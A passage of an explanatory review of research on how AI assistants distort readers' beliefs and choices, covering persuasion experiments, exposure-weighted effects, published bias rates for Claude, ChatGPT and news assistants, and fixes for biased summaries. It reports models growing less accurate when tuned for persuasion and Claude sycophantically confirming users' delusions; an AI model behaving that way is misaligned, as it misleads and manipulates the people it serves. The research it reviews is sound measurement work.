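A simpler count, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, has predicted changes of opinion much better. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 participants. They randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to moral values or providing facts and evidence. GPT-4o then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

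The instruction to provide information worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had trained for general use. These percentages describe differences between group averages, so they don't show how well the count predicts one person's response.

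The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. GPT-4o's March 2025 version made accurate claims 62% of the time with the information strategy, compared with 78% under other strategies. The table shows the results of changing the training instead of the instructions.

| Change in training | Persuasion, points | Accurate claims, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Open models choose the reply that a second model rates most persuasive | +2.3 | −2.2 |
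| Open models imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Imitating successful conversations improved the models' accuracy without making them less persuasive. But in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the study. That is more than six inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

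False claims may be a by-product of making many claims, rather than a cause of the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this is a weak test of whether false claims help persuade people. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

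Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing the dose directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared current models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly. In one condition, the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, about 55 words every 92 seconds. The number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points. The models then did no better than coached debaters.

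Across the 13 conditions in that study, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Readers were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much readers felt that the other side had lied or made things up. A fact-check therefore measures something important, but it is a poor guide to how persuasive readers will find the text.

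### A count that predicts opinions may not predict actions

The best predictor also depends on the outcome measured. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after talking to a model, in two experiments with 14,779 participants. In the second experiment, the models used one of eight strategies. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined several techniques.

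Across conditions, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 in the study's first experiment and 0.18 in its second. The experiments had only 15 and 8 conditions, so the true correlation could still be fairly strong and positive. The comparison of strategies is more convincing, because the strategies differed significantly in signing and the information strategy ranked last.

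An additional analysis offers an explanation, as attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Facts can persuade an opponent, but someone who already agrees may only need a push to act. So a feature of a product summary that changes star ratings may not change purchases.

### Multiplying shares by effects

Even a perfect count needs an effect to go with it. Suppose that a model produces several kinds of content, each with its own average effect on readers. The overall average is then:

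average effect = Σ (share of each kind × effect of that kind)

Here the share is of the text people read, which may differ from the share of the text a model writes. For example, a misleading summary of a popular product can reach thousands more shoppers than a summary of an obscure one. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so ordinary content with a large audience usually has more total impact than unusually persuasive content with a typical one.

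Allen (2025) made this calculation for vaccine content on Facebook in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, combining experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 links. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more per view than unflagged posts that encouraged scepticism. But the unflagged posts had 46 times the total impact because many more people saw them. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, one *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor's death after vaccination got over six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined.

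Nobody has done the same for model summaries, but the San Diego counts by Alessa and colleagues can illustrate the arithmetic. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarised Amazon reviews, 7.9% of summaries became more positive and 8.1% more negative. The first illustration assumes that every shift changes the chance of buying by 32 percentage points, the figure from the purchase experiment, and that unchanged summaries have no effect.

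| Kind of summary | Share | Assumed effect, points | Contribution, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More positive than the review | 7.9% | +32 | +2.5 |
| More negative than the review | 8.1% | −32 | −2.6 |
| Same label | 84.0% | 0 | 0 |
| All summaries | 100% | | −0.1 |

The average effect on purchases is almost zero, although 16% of summaries changed. A shop's total sales would barely change, but among 1,000 readers at least 50 would decide differently. About half of them would buy something they would otherwise have left, and the rest would leave something they would otherwise have bought. A study of harm therefore has to report the effects in each direction as well as the average.

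The assumption of equal effects is also doubtful. In the Amazon experiment by Wang and colleagues, a negative summary shown before the reviews moved product ratings about five times as far as a positive one. If shifts in tone had similarly unequal effects, the positive and negative effects would not cancel out, and the average effect would be clearly negative.

For a second illustration, take only the kind of change that the purchase experiment tested. GPT-3.5-turbo turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary in 4.0% of cases. If each of these raised purchases by 32 points and all other summaries had no effect, the average would be:

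4.0% × 32 points ≈ 1.3 points

That is about 13 extra purchases per 1,000 readers. This estimate rests on several generous assumptions. One is that the milder examples included in the 4.0% have as large an effect as the extreme examples that produced the 32 points. If each participant's answers were closely related, the statistical uncertainty in the experiment alone would allow anything from 4 to 21 extra purchases per 1,000.

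The share is also uncertain. Labelling errors could explain all of GPT-3.5-turbo's shifts from neutral to positive, but they could not easily explain why its shifts from negative to positive outnumber those from positive to negative by 1.2% of summaries. Counting only that 1.2% would reduce the estimate to 0.4 points.

The most important assumption behind the 1.3-point gain is that the other 96% of summaries have no effect. But GPT-3.5-turbo also turned positive reviews neutral in 7.4% of cases. If each of those summaries lowered purchases by 17 points, they would cancel out the entire gain. No one has measured that effect, so 1.3 points is not an estimate of how summaries affect sales.

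### The missing experiment

To measure the average effect directly, researchers would have to test a random sample of ordinary output on readers. None of the experiments on summaries has done this. A suitable design could work as follows:

1. Draw summaries at random from those that people actually see, giving more weight to those with more readers.
2. Randomly assign each participant to the summary or to a reference text, such as the original review or a careful human summary.
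3. Record a decision, and ask again weeks later.
4. Estimate the effect of each summary, and compare it with how much the summary changed the tone, emphasis or facts.

The final step makes this a dose-response study, which measures how the effect grows with the amount of alteration. Since the framing-change fraction doesn't record how much each summary changed, the researchers would need a graded measure or a set of edited versions. For the tablet review, they could write summaries that keep all the praise, half of it or none, with the same complaints in each.

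The relationship between frequency and effect may not be linear. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling has the same effect. If the fall of 4.2 points came entirely from having fewer claims, one more claim would add about 0.3 points to a conversation with 12 claims but 0.1 to one with 36. With altered summaries, by contrast, small changes could have no effect until the overall verdict flips.

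The number of altered texts a person reads is another kind of dose. In that study, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. A single summary's effect probably fades faster than that of a 14-minute conversation, so any lasting effect is likely to depend on repeated exposure.

Cost is probably the main obstacle. If the true average effect were 1.3 percentage points and about half of people would buy the product anyway, researchers would need about 23,000 independent choices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They could save money by testing more of the rare reversals and then weighting each kind of summary by its real share. But they would still need precise estimates for the common kinds, because an effect of just one percentage point among the other 96% of summaries would contribute almost as much to the average as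 all the reversals.

Machine learning could extend the results to texts that no participant has read. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, Allen's team used thousands of survey results and AI to estimate the effect of each Facebook post. For summaries, researchers would have to check such predictions on new texts, because a model trained on reactions to headlamp reviews might predict reactions to medical notes poorly.

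### Finding the features that move readers

A dose-response study would show that altered texts have larger effects, but not which part of the alteration causes them. For example, a negative summary may also be shorter, mention different features and sound more confident. Researchers can separate these differences in several ways, each with its own weakness.

One option is to randomise the instructions, as in the 2025 persuasion study. But we can attribute the resulting differences in opinion to the number of claims only if the instructions affect readers through that number alone. That is unlikely, since a model instructed to tell stories changes its tone and structure as well as its facts. The limits on length and speed in the 2026 study have the same problem, because shorter and slower messages also give readers more time to think of counterarguments.

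Editing one feature by hand avoids much of this. For example, researchers could restore the missing praise in half the copies of a summary and add the same number of neutral words to the other half. The second edit works like the paraphrase control for gender swaps. But careful editing takes time, so researchers may test only a few texts.

Testing only a few texts is risky because the same choice can help in one message and hurt in another, as O'Keefe and Hoeken found. A study that compares two versions of one summary can only measure the edit's effect in that summary, even with 10,000 readers. A study with 200 summaries and 50 readers for each would estimate the effect in any single text much less precisely, but it would give a far better estimate of the feature's usual effect and how often that effect reverses.

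## Rates measured in assistants already in public use

Researchers need real conversations or realistic questions to measure how often people encounter biased text in ordinary use. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rates from their own assistants' traffic, while broadcasters and universities have questioned public assistants and graded the answers. The published rates range from under 0.01% to 45%, mostly because the studies count different things.

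### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next, so the team mainly measured the potential for three kinds of harm:

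- **Reality distortion potential**, where the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.
- **Value judgement distortion potential**, where the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant.
- **Action distortion potential**, where the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote.

Each has four levels, from none to severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief or giving biased information is moderate, and confirming a delusion or making up information is severe. A slanted but accurate text like the tablet summary would be moderate at most, so the study's best-known rate, which covers only severe cases, would not include it.

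The analysis protects users' privacy by having models read the conversations:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for each kind of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as the user being in a crisis or treating Claude as an authority.
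3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the harm had happened.
4. Opus described the behaviour in the flagged conversations, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone verbatim.

The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
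| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Observed distortion of beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Observed distortion of actions | 0.018% | 270 |

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The observed rates would be 48,000 conversations a day with distorted beliefs and 18,000 with distorted actions. These figures count conversations, not people, since one person can have many. Another company's assistant may also behave differently from Claude.

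Reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with users. For example, it told some users who believed they were under surveillance that their evidence was "CONFIRMED". The next most common cause was false precision about things nobody can know. Claude rarely made things up outright. Users usually asked for the validation and then built on it, so most of these conversations escalated.

The problem was most common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

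### Potential harm and observed harm

Sharma and colleagues counted a harm as observed when the conversation contained a sign of it. Some users ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

The team looked for signs of harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% to get 63% does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm. Their analysis of behaviour covers 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If those are all the flagged conversations in the sample, about one in ten showed a distorted belief. The same calculation for actions gives about one in fifty (270 of 13,172).

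Sharma and colleagues regard the observed rates as a lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Most users with distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. However, the rates may overstate the harm Claude caused. A person who arrives convinced that coworkers are following them might have confronted those coworkers anyway. Measuring induced bias requires knowing what the same people would have believed without Claude, and the study had no comparison group to show this.

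The team compared the ratings with human labels, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This test is lenient, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The test also counts confusing moderate with severe as agreement, although the 0.076% rate depends on that distinction. If Opus rated 5% of the moderate cases as severe, they would make up roughly 300 of the 1,140 severe cases.

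The initial screening missed just over 10% of the conversations that had moderate or severe ratings. If it missed severe reality distortion equally often, the corrected rate would be about 0.084%. Sharma and colleagues describe the results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

### Why the rate may have risen

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the team studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

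Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the new models may not explain it, because the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. Personal subjects also became more common, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users also showed more signs of vulnerability. They may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started rating conversations.

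Better models could raise the rate without causing more harm. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with distortion potential and 300 complaints about basic failures, such as broken code. If a new model prevents 200 of those failures and users no longer rate those conversations, 800 rated conversations remain. The same 50 then make up 6.25% of the total instead of 5%. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

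### Users approved of the flagged conversations

For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, which suggests that they hadn't noticed it was false. It was well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. This is partly because the classifier looked for expressions of regret when identifying these conversations.

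Users rate a whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more balanced one. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated flattering replies as higher in quality, are better evidence that people approve of agreement itself.

Developers can train models on what users prefer, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were distorting about as often as the replies in general, so using the preference model neither increased nor reduced distortion, though selecting for thumbs up might increase it.

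### OpenAI's estimate for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) contains a much lower rate, for a narrower problem. OpenAI wrote about 500 test questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

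- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These scores measure severity as well as frequency, so 0.107 does not mean that 10.7% of answers were biased. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. The most common forms of bias were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification of the user's stance.

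OpenAI then applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses had nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. How much higher depends on the share of traffic that is political, which OpenAI doesn't give.

Anthropic has published that share for Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses were political, a rate of 0.01% of all responses would be:

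0.01% / 5.75% ≈ 0.17% of political responses

The share of conversations that are political also changes. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day. If an assistant were biased in a constant 0.17% of political responses, such an increase in political conversations would still raise its overall rate of bias from 0.01% to 0.017%.

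OpenAI does not say how many responses it sampled or what score counted as a sign of bias. There must have been a cutoff, because even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. A lower cutoff would have produced a higher rate. The test also left out web search, so the scores don't cover the choice of sources, which matters for questions about the news.

### Later tests of political bias

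Anthropic tests its models for political bias with paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing political sides. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the score partly reflects how well a model engages with opposing perspectives, and that the test also tracks refusals. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Open-Source Tool to Test AI Political Bias* reports a score of 94% for Claude. Newer Claude models scored 99% in October 2026.

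The second figure comes from *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The Stochastic Parrot could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind the 99%. In its own test, a judge from outside Anthropic rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. A result of 34 is compatible with a true rate from 82% to 98%, so a test of that size can't distinguish 94% from 99%. Like other swap tests, it misses anything both answers leave out.

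For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested ChatGPT as people have it set up. Just before the midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races asked it political questions from their own accounts. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much the answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Two AI judges then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

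With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Personalised answers also differed from unpersonalised ones by about 0.1 points more than two unpersonalised answers differed from each other. The results are preliminary and the effect is small, but it is latent bias in a public product. The bias came from what the answers emphasised, while their sources and tone hardly changed. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers (0.35%).

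A different question can produce a very different rate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the design studio Convovo told models to name one candidate without hedging. Across nearly 500 races, an OpenAI model picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, and that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

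Convovo's results show which way the models lean when they have to choose, and CITP found that ChatGPT rarely makes a choice when it doesn't have to. In October, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. That would be 10,000 requests in 100 million conversations. At the rate CITP found for ChatGPT, about 35 of them would get an outright recommendation. If everyone used Convovo's wording and the assistant complied, all 10,000 would get one.

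### News answers graded by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how assistants answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences, and the prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers.

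The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates found by individual broadcasters.

| Issue | All broadcasters | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sources missing or not supporting the claims | 31% | 14% to 51% |
| Factual errors, including wrong quotations | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Too little context | 14% | 4% to 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% to 17% |
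| Opinion added and attributed to the broadcaster | 6% | 2% to 15% |
| Any of these | 45% | 26% to 67% |

The headline figure of 45% mainly reflects problems with sources and factual errors, and only the issues with context and opinion resemble framing. An answer can have several issues, so adding their rates could count it more than once. The 6% for added opinion covers only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content, and the 141 cases found are 5% of all answers. Together, issues with context and opinion affected at least 14% of answers, if the three issues overlapped as much as possible, and at most about 25%, if none overlapped.

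Missing context can make an answer misleading. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11%. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

Problems with opinion often arose because the assistant left out whose opinion it was. Copilot told Czech Radio as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, a view that a politician had expressed in an interview. In other answers, the assistant added its own opinion. ChatGPT called President Trump's method of setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

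Copilot had significant issues with context in 23% of its answers, compared with around 10% for each of the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. Gemini had trouble with sources in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the others, which raised the overall figure considerably.

The choice of questions also affected the results. Not counting problems with sources, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A test with more questions like the second would have found a much lower rate of significant issues in the same assistants.

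The differences between broadcasters, whose rates ranged from 26% to 67%, are too large to be chance. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points around 45%. Assistants may work better in some languages, or some journalists may have graded more strictly. The journalists were all grading answers that used their own employer's work, so they knew enough to spot distortions but also had a stake in the result.

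At the BBC alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%. The earlier round had 362 answers and the later one had 237, so the 14-point drop has a margin of error of about eight points, and there was probably some improvement. In its press release, EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

A 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). This doesn't update the broadcasters' figures on framing, because an assistant can reject false stories and still leave out context.

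### Why the shares differ so much

The table compares five of the published rates. The last row is the average from the San Diego study of summaries.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Responses with signs of political bias | All ChatGPT responses | Under 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe reality distortion potential | All sampled Claude conversations | 0.076% |
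| CITP | Answers that recommend a candidate | Answers to requests for voting advice | 0.35% |
| EBU | Answers with significantly too little context | Answers to 30 news questions | 14% |
| San Diego study | Summaries with a different tone label | Summaries of reviews and interviews | 26.4% |

The OpenAI and Claude rates include all conversations about code and other subjects where the problem could hardly arise, while the other three cover only text where it could arise. The thresholds for counting a case also differ, from any change of label in the San Diego study to the confirmation of a delusion in the Claude study.

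The Claude results show how much these choices can change the rate within one set of conversations. The two middle rows are estimates from the numbers of flagged conversations, again assuming those numbers are complete.

| Conversations | Problem counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | Any of the three kinds, moderate or severe | About 8% |
| All | Any of the three kinds, moderate or severe | 0.9% to 1.9% |
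| All | Reality distortion only, moderate or severe | 0.5% |
| All | Reality distortion only, severe | 0.076% |

The top rate is about 100 times the bottom one, although the same model rated the same week of conversations.

A similar calculation can turn a rate from the San Diego study into one as small as OpenAI's. GPT-3.5-turbo changed the tone label of 16% of product reviews. Suppose that one conversation in 100 consists of a request for such a summary, and that the average conversation has five responses. Both numbers are invented, but the steps are the ones that separate the published rates:

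1. Changed summaries make up 16% of review summaries.
2. They make up 0.16% of all conversations.
3. Counting only complete reversals between positive and negative, which were 1.6% of review summaries, leaves 0.016% of all conversations.
4. With one summary among every five responses in those conversations and five responses in every other conversation, the reversals make up about 0.003% of all responses.

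A company could truthfully publish the last figure, and a critic could truthfully publish the first. The 16% rate is the relevant one for a shopper about to read a summary, though errors by the model judge may account for much of it. The 0.003% rate is more useful for comparing this problem with others across the service.

The rates were also judged against different standards, and converting them to the same denominator would not remove that difference. OpenAI used its own standard of objectivity, and the broadcasters used the standards of public-service journalism. Neither had a human baseline. If journalists graded human-written answers to the same 30 questions without knowing who wrote them, and found too little context in 5%, the assistants' excess over the human rate would be nine percentage points rather than 14.

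Online shops could measure how summaries affect real purchases, because they choose which products have one. A shop could add summaries to a random half of its products and compare the change in sales between the two halves. If sales rose by 6% with summaries and 4% without, the summaries would have added about two percentage points to sales growth. Star ratings would be worth tracking for longer, since buyers misled by a flattering summary might leave worse reviews after using the product.

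## Ways to reduce biased output and to test assistants before release

A company that finds its summariser distorts customers' reviews can try to fix it before deciding whether to release it. Alessa and colleagues made the widest comparison of such fixes, trying 18 on three small models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. Fifteen of the fixes are for summaries, and three are for the true-or-false test on news. Some change only the prompt. Others split or reorder the source, or intervene while the model is choosing its words.

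### How the main fixes work

The easiest fix to understand is summarising each third of the source separately. The model gets about a third of the total length for each, and a program joins the parts. The first third of the tablet review is nearly all praise, so this method would give about a third of the summary to what the customer liked, instead of half a sentence. However, every part gets equal space whether or not it matters. In a radio interview, the host's introduction would get as much room as the most important answer.

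Mirostat decoding adjusts how adventurous the model is, word by word. After each word, it calculates a "surprise", which is high if the model had given that word a low probability p. It then updates a running value μ, which sets the temperature T for the next word:

surprise = −ln p

new μ = old μ − 0.1 × (surprise − 2.0)

T = e^μ

Suppose T is 1, so μ is 0, and the model picks a word it had given a 5% chance. The surprise is 3.0, so μ falls to −0.1 and the temperature to 0.90, which shifts the next choice toward likelier words. If the word had been given a 50% chance, the temperature would have risen to 1.14. Alessa and colleagues expected steady unpredictability to stop the model from dwelling on the opening sentences, but the formula doesn't refer to the source, so the link is indirect. The target surprise of 2.0, which corresponds to a word with a 14% chance, also seems high for a summary,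 where many words are easy to predict from the text. The method may therefore make the wording more random.

A third method multiplies the probability of negative words by 0.3 and that of keywords from the middle of the source by 2, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, suppose the next word could be "unreliable" (50%), "adequate" (30%) or "light" (20%), where "unreliable" is a negative word and "light" is a keyword from the middle. The weighted values are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40, which become 18%, 35% and 47% after rescaling, so "light" goes from the least likely word to the most likely.

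The awareness prompt adds almost no overhead. It describes the model as an unbiased summariser and instructs it to keep the sentiment of the original text and not leave out its middle.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

The table shows the results that Alessa and colleagues selected for Llama-3-8B, plus the model's framing results on interviews from their full tables. Similarity is the summary's average similarity to the three parts of the review. Shuffling the sentences was a diagnostic test, and nobody proposes it as a fix.

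| Method | Similarity, reviews | Primacy score, reviews | Framing changed, reviews | Framing changed, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Each third separately | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 26.6% |
| Mirostat decoding | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% | 31.3% |
| Shuffled sentences | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% | 27.0% |
| Negative words down-weighted | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% | 24.9% |
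| Awareness prompt | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% | 21.0% |

The best framing result on reviews is 13.6%, compared with 14.5% without a fix. The 0.9-point difference is smaller than the standard error of a single rate measured on 1,000 summaries, which is about 1.1 points. Both rates come from the same reviews, which could make the comparison more precise, but the difference would still be significant only if the two sets of summaries differed in whether the tone had changed on no more than about 20 of the 1,000 reviews. That is unlikely, because the method changed the text enough to more than double the primacy score. The 13.6% is also the best of 15 attempts, and even if none of the 15 fixes had any effect, the best result would probably look slightly better than no fix by chance.

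There may have been little to fix. If the model judge's labelling errors are independent, they alone could produce a rate of about 15% on reviews, and changing the summariser would not remove them. In that case, results on this model would not distinguish a good fix from a useless one.

Every method in the table raised the primacy score. In the full results, which cover 15 methods, three models and two kinds of text, the score rose in 89 of 90 cases. The exception is Mirostat decoding with Phi-3 on reviews. Since 11 of the 15 methods were designed to reduce primacy, an increase this consistent suggests a problem with the comparison.

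Five prompts, including one that asks the model to fill in blanks for each part and one that asks it to criticise and rewrite its draft, gave Llama-3-8B almost identical scores on reviews. The summaries' similarity to each third of the review differs by no more than 0.001 between prompts, and the primacy scores all lie between 21.8% and 22.9%. The difference from the run without a fix therefore probably comes from something the prompts share, such as longer summaries, rather than from what each one asks for. If so, it is fairer to compare summarising each third separately with these prompts, and its primacy score of 15.1% would be an improvement. Running a plain prompt with summaries of the same length would show whether length explains the difference.

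### The same fix on other models

Alessa and colleagues write that other models and texts follow a similar pattern, but their full results vary widely. The table shows the share of summaries with changed framing for the other two models.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | Phi-3-mini, reviews | Phi-3-mini, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 14.9% | 22.1% | 34.5% | 26.2% |
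| Each third separately | 20.7% | 29.4% | 22.6% | 27.8% |
| Mirostat decoding | 20.0% | 31.2% | 33.2% | 34.3% |
| Negative words down-weighted | 18.9% | 29.6% | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| Awareness prompt | 24.0% | 20.9% | 25.5% | 24.9% |

On reviews, the awareness prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate by nine percentage points and lowered Phi-3's by nine. All 15 methods lowered Phi-3's rate on reviews, by up to 12 points, and raised Llama-3.2-3B's. Most of Phi-3's improvements are too large to be chance. Phi-3 started with by far the highest rate, so it had the most room to improve.

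On interviews, Mirostat decoding did worst of the 15 methods for every model, which fits the suspicion that it makes wording more random. Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering the temperature made summaries of research less likely to overgeneralise, which also suggests that extra randomness makes output worse. The awareness prompt lowered the rate on interviews for all three models, but by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, and even the three drops together could be due to chance.

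A company therefore has to test a fix on its own model and its own kind of text, and repeat the test when either changes. It cannot simply pick a fix from a published table. In the abstract of the December version, Alessa and colleagues report "the effectiveness of targeted interventions", but the July tables don't justify that much optimism.

### Why fewer negative words could make things worse

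A fix that pushes every summary in one direction can worsen errors in that direction. Down-weighting negative words, for example, can only help where a model has made the tone too negative. Without a fix, 1.3% of Llama-3-8B's review summaries were negative when the review was neutral or positive. Another 6.5% were more positive than the review, and down-weighting negative words would tend to increase that share.

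Upward shifts like those raised purchases in the San Diego experiment. A fix could lower the framing-change fraction slightly while producing more of the summaries most likely to mislead a shopper. The published results give only the total for each method, so they don't show whether this happened. The interviews give a hint, because the total there rose by three points even though the method had much more to correct. Without a fix, 8.0% of Llama-3-8B's interview summaries went from neutral to negative.

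The purchase experiment compared original reviews with altered summaries, so it doesn't show whether any of the fixes would have helped shoppers. A shop can also change the page instead of the model, for example by putting a few contrasting reviews above the summary. This would be easy to test and would work with any model. In the Amazon experiment by Wang and colleagues, a negative summary moved ratings less than half as far when people had read the reviews first.

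### Asking the model how sure it is

Three of the 18 fixes concern the test in which models judged whether news was true or false. One was to tell the model when its training data ended. On recent news, this lowered the share of pairs that each model got right, perhaps because the model still had to answer "True" or "False". Another was to set strict rules for when to answer "True", which raised Llama-3-8B's share by one point and lowered Phi-3's from 8% to 3%.

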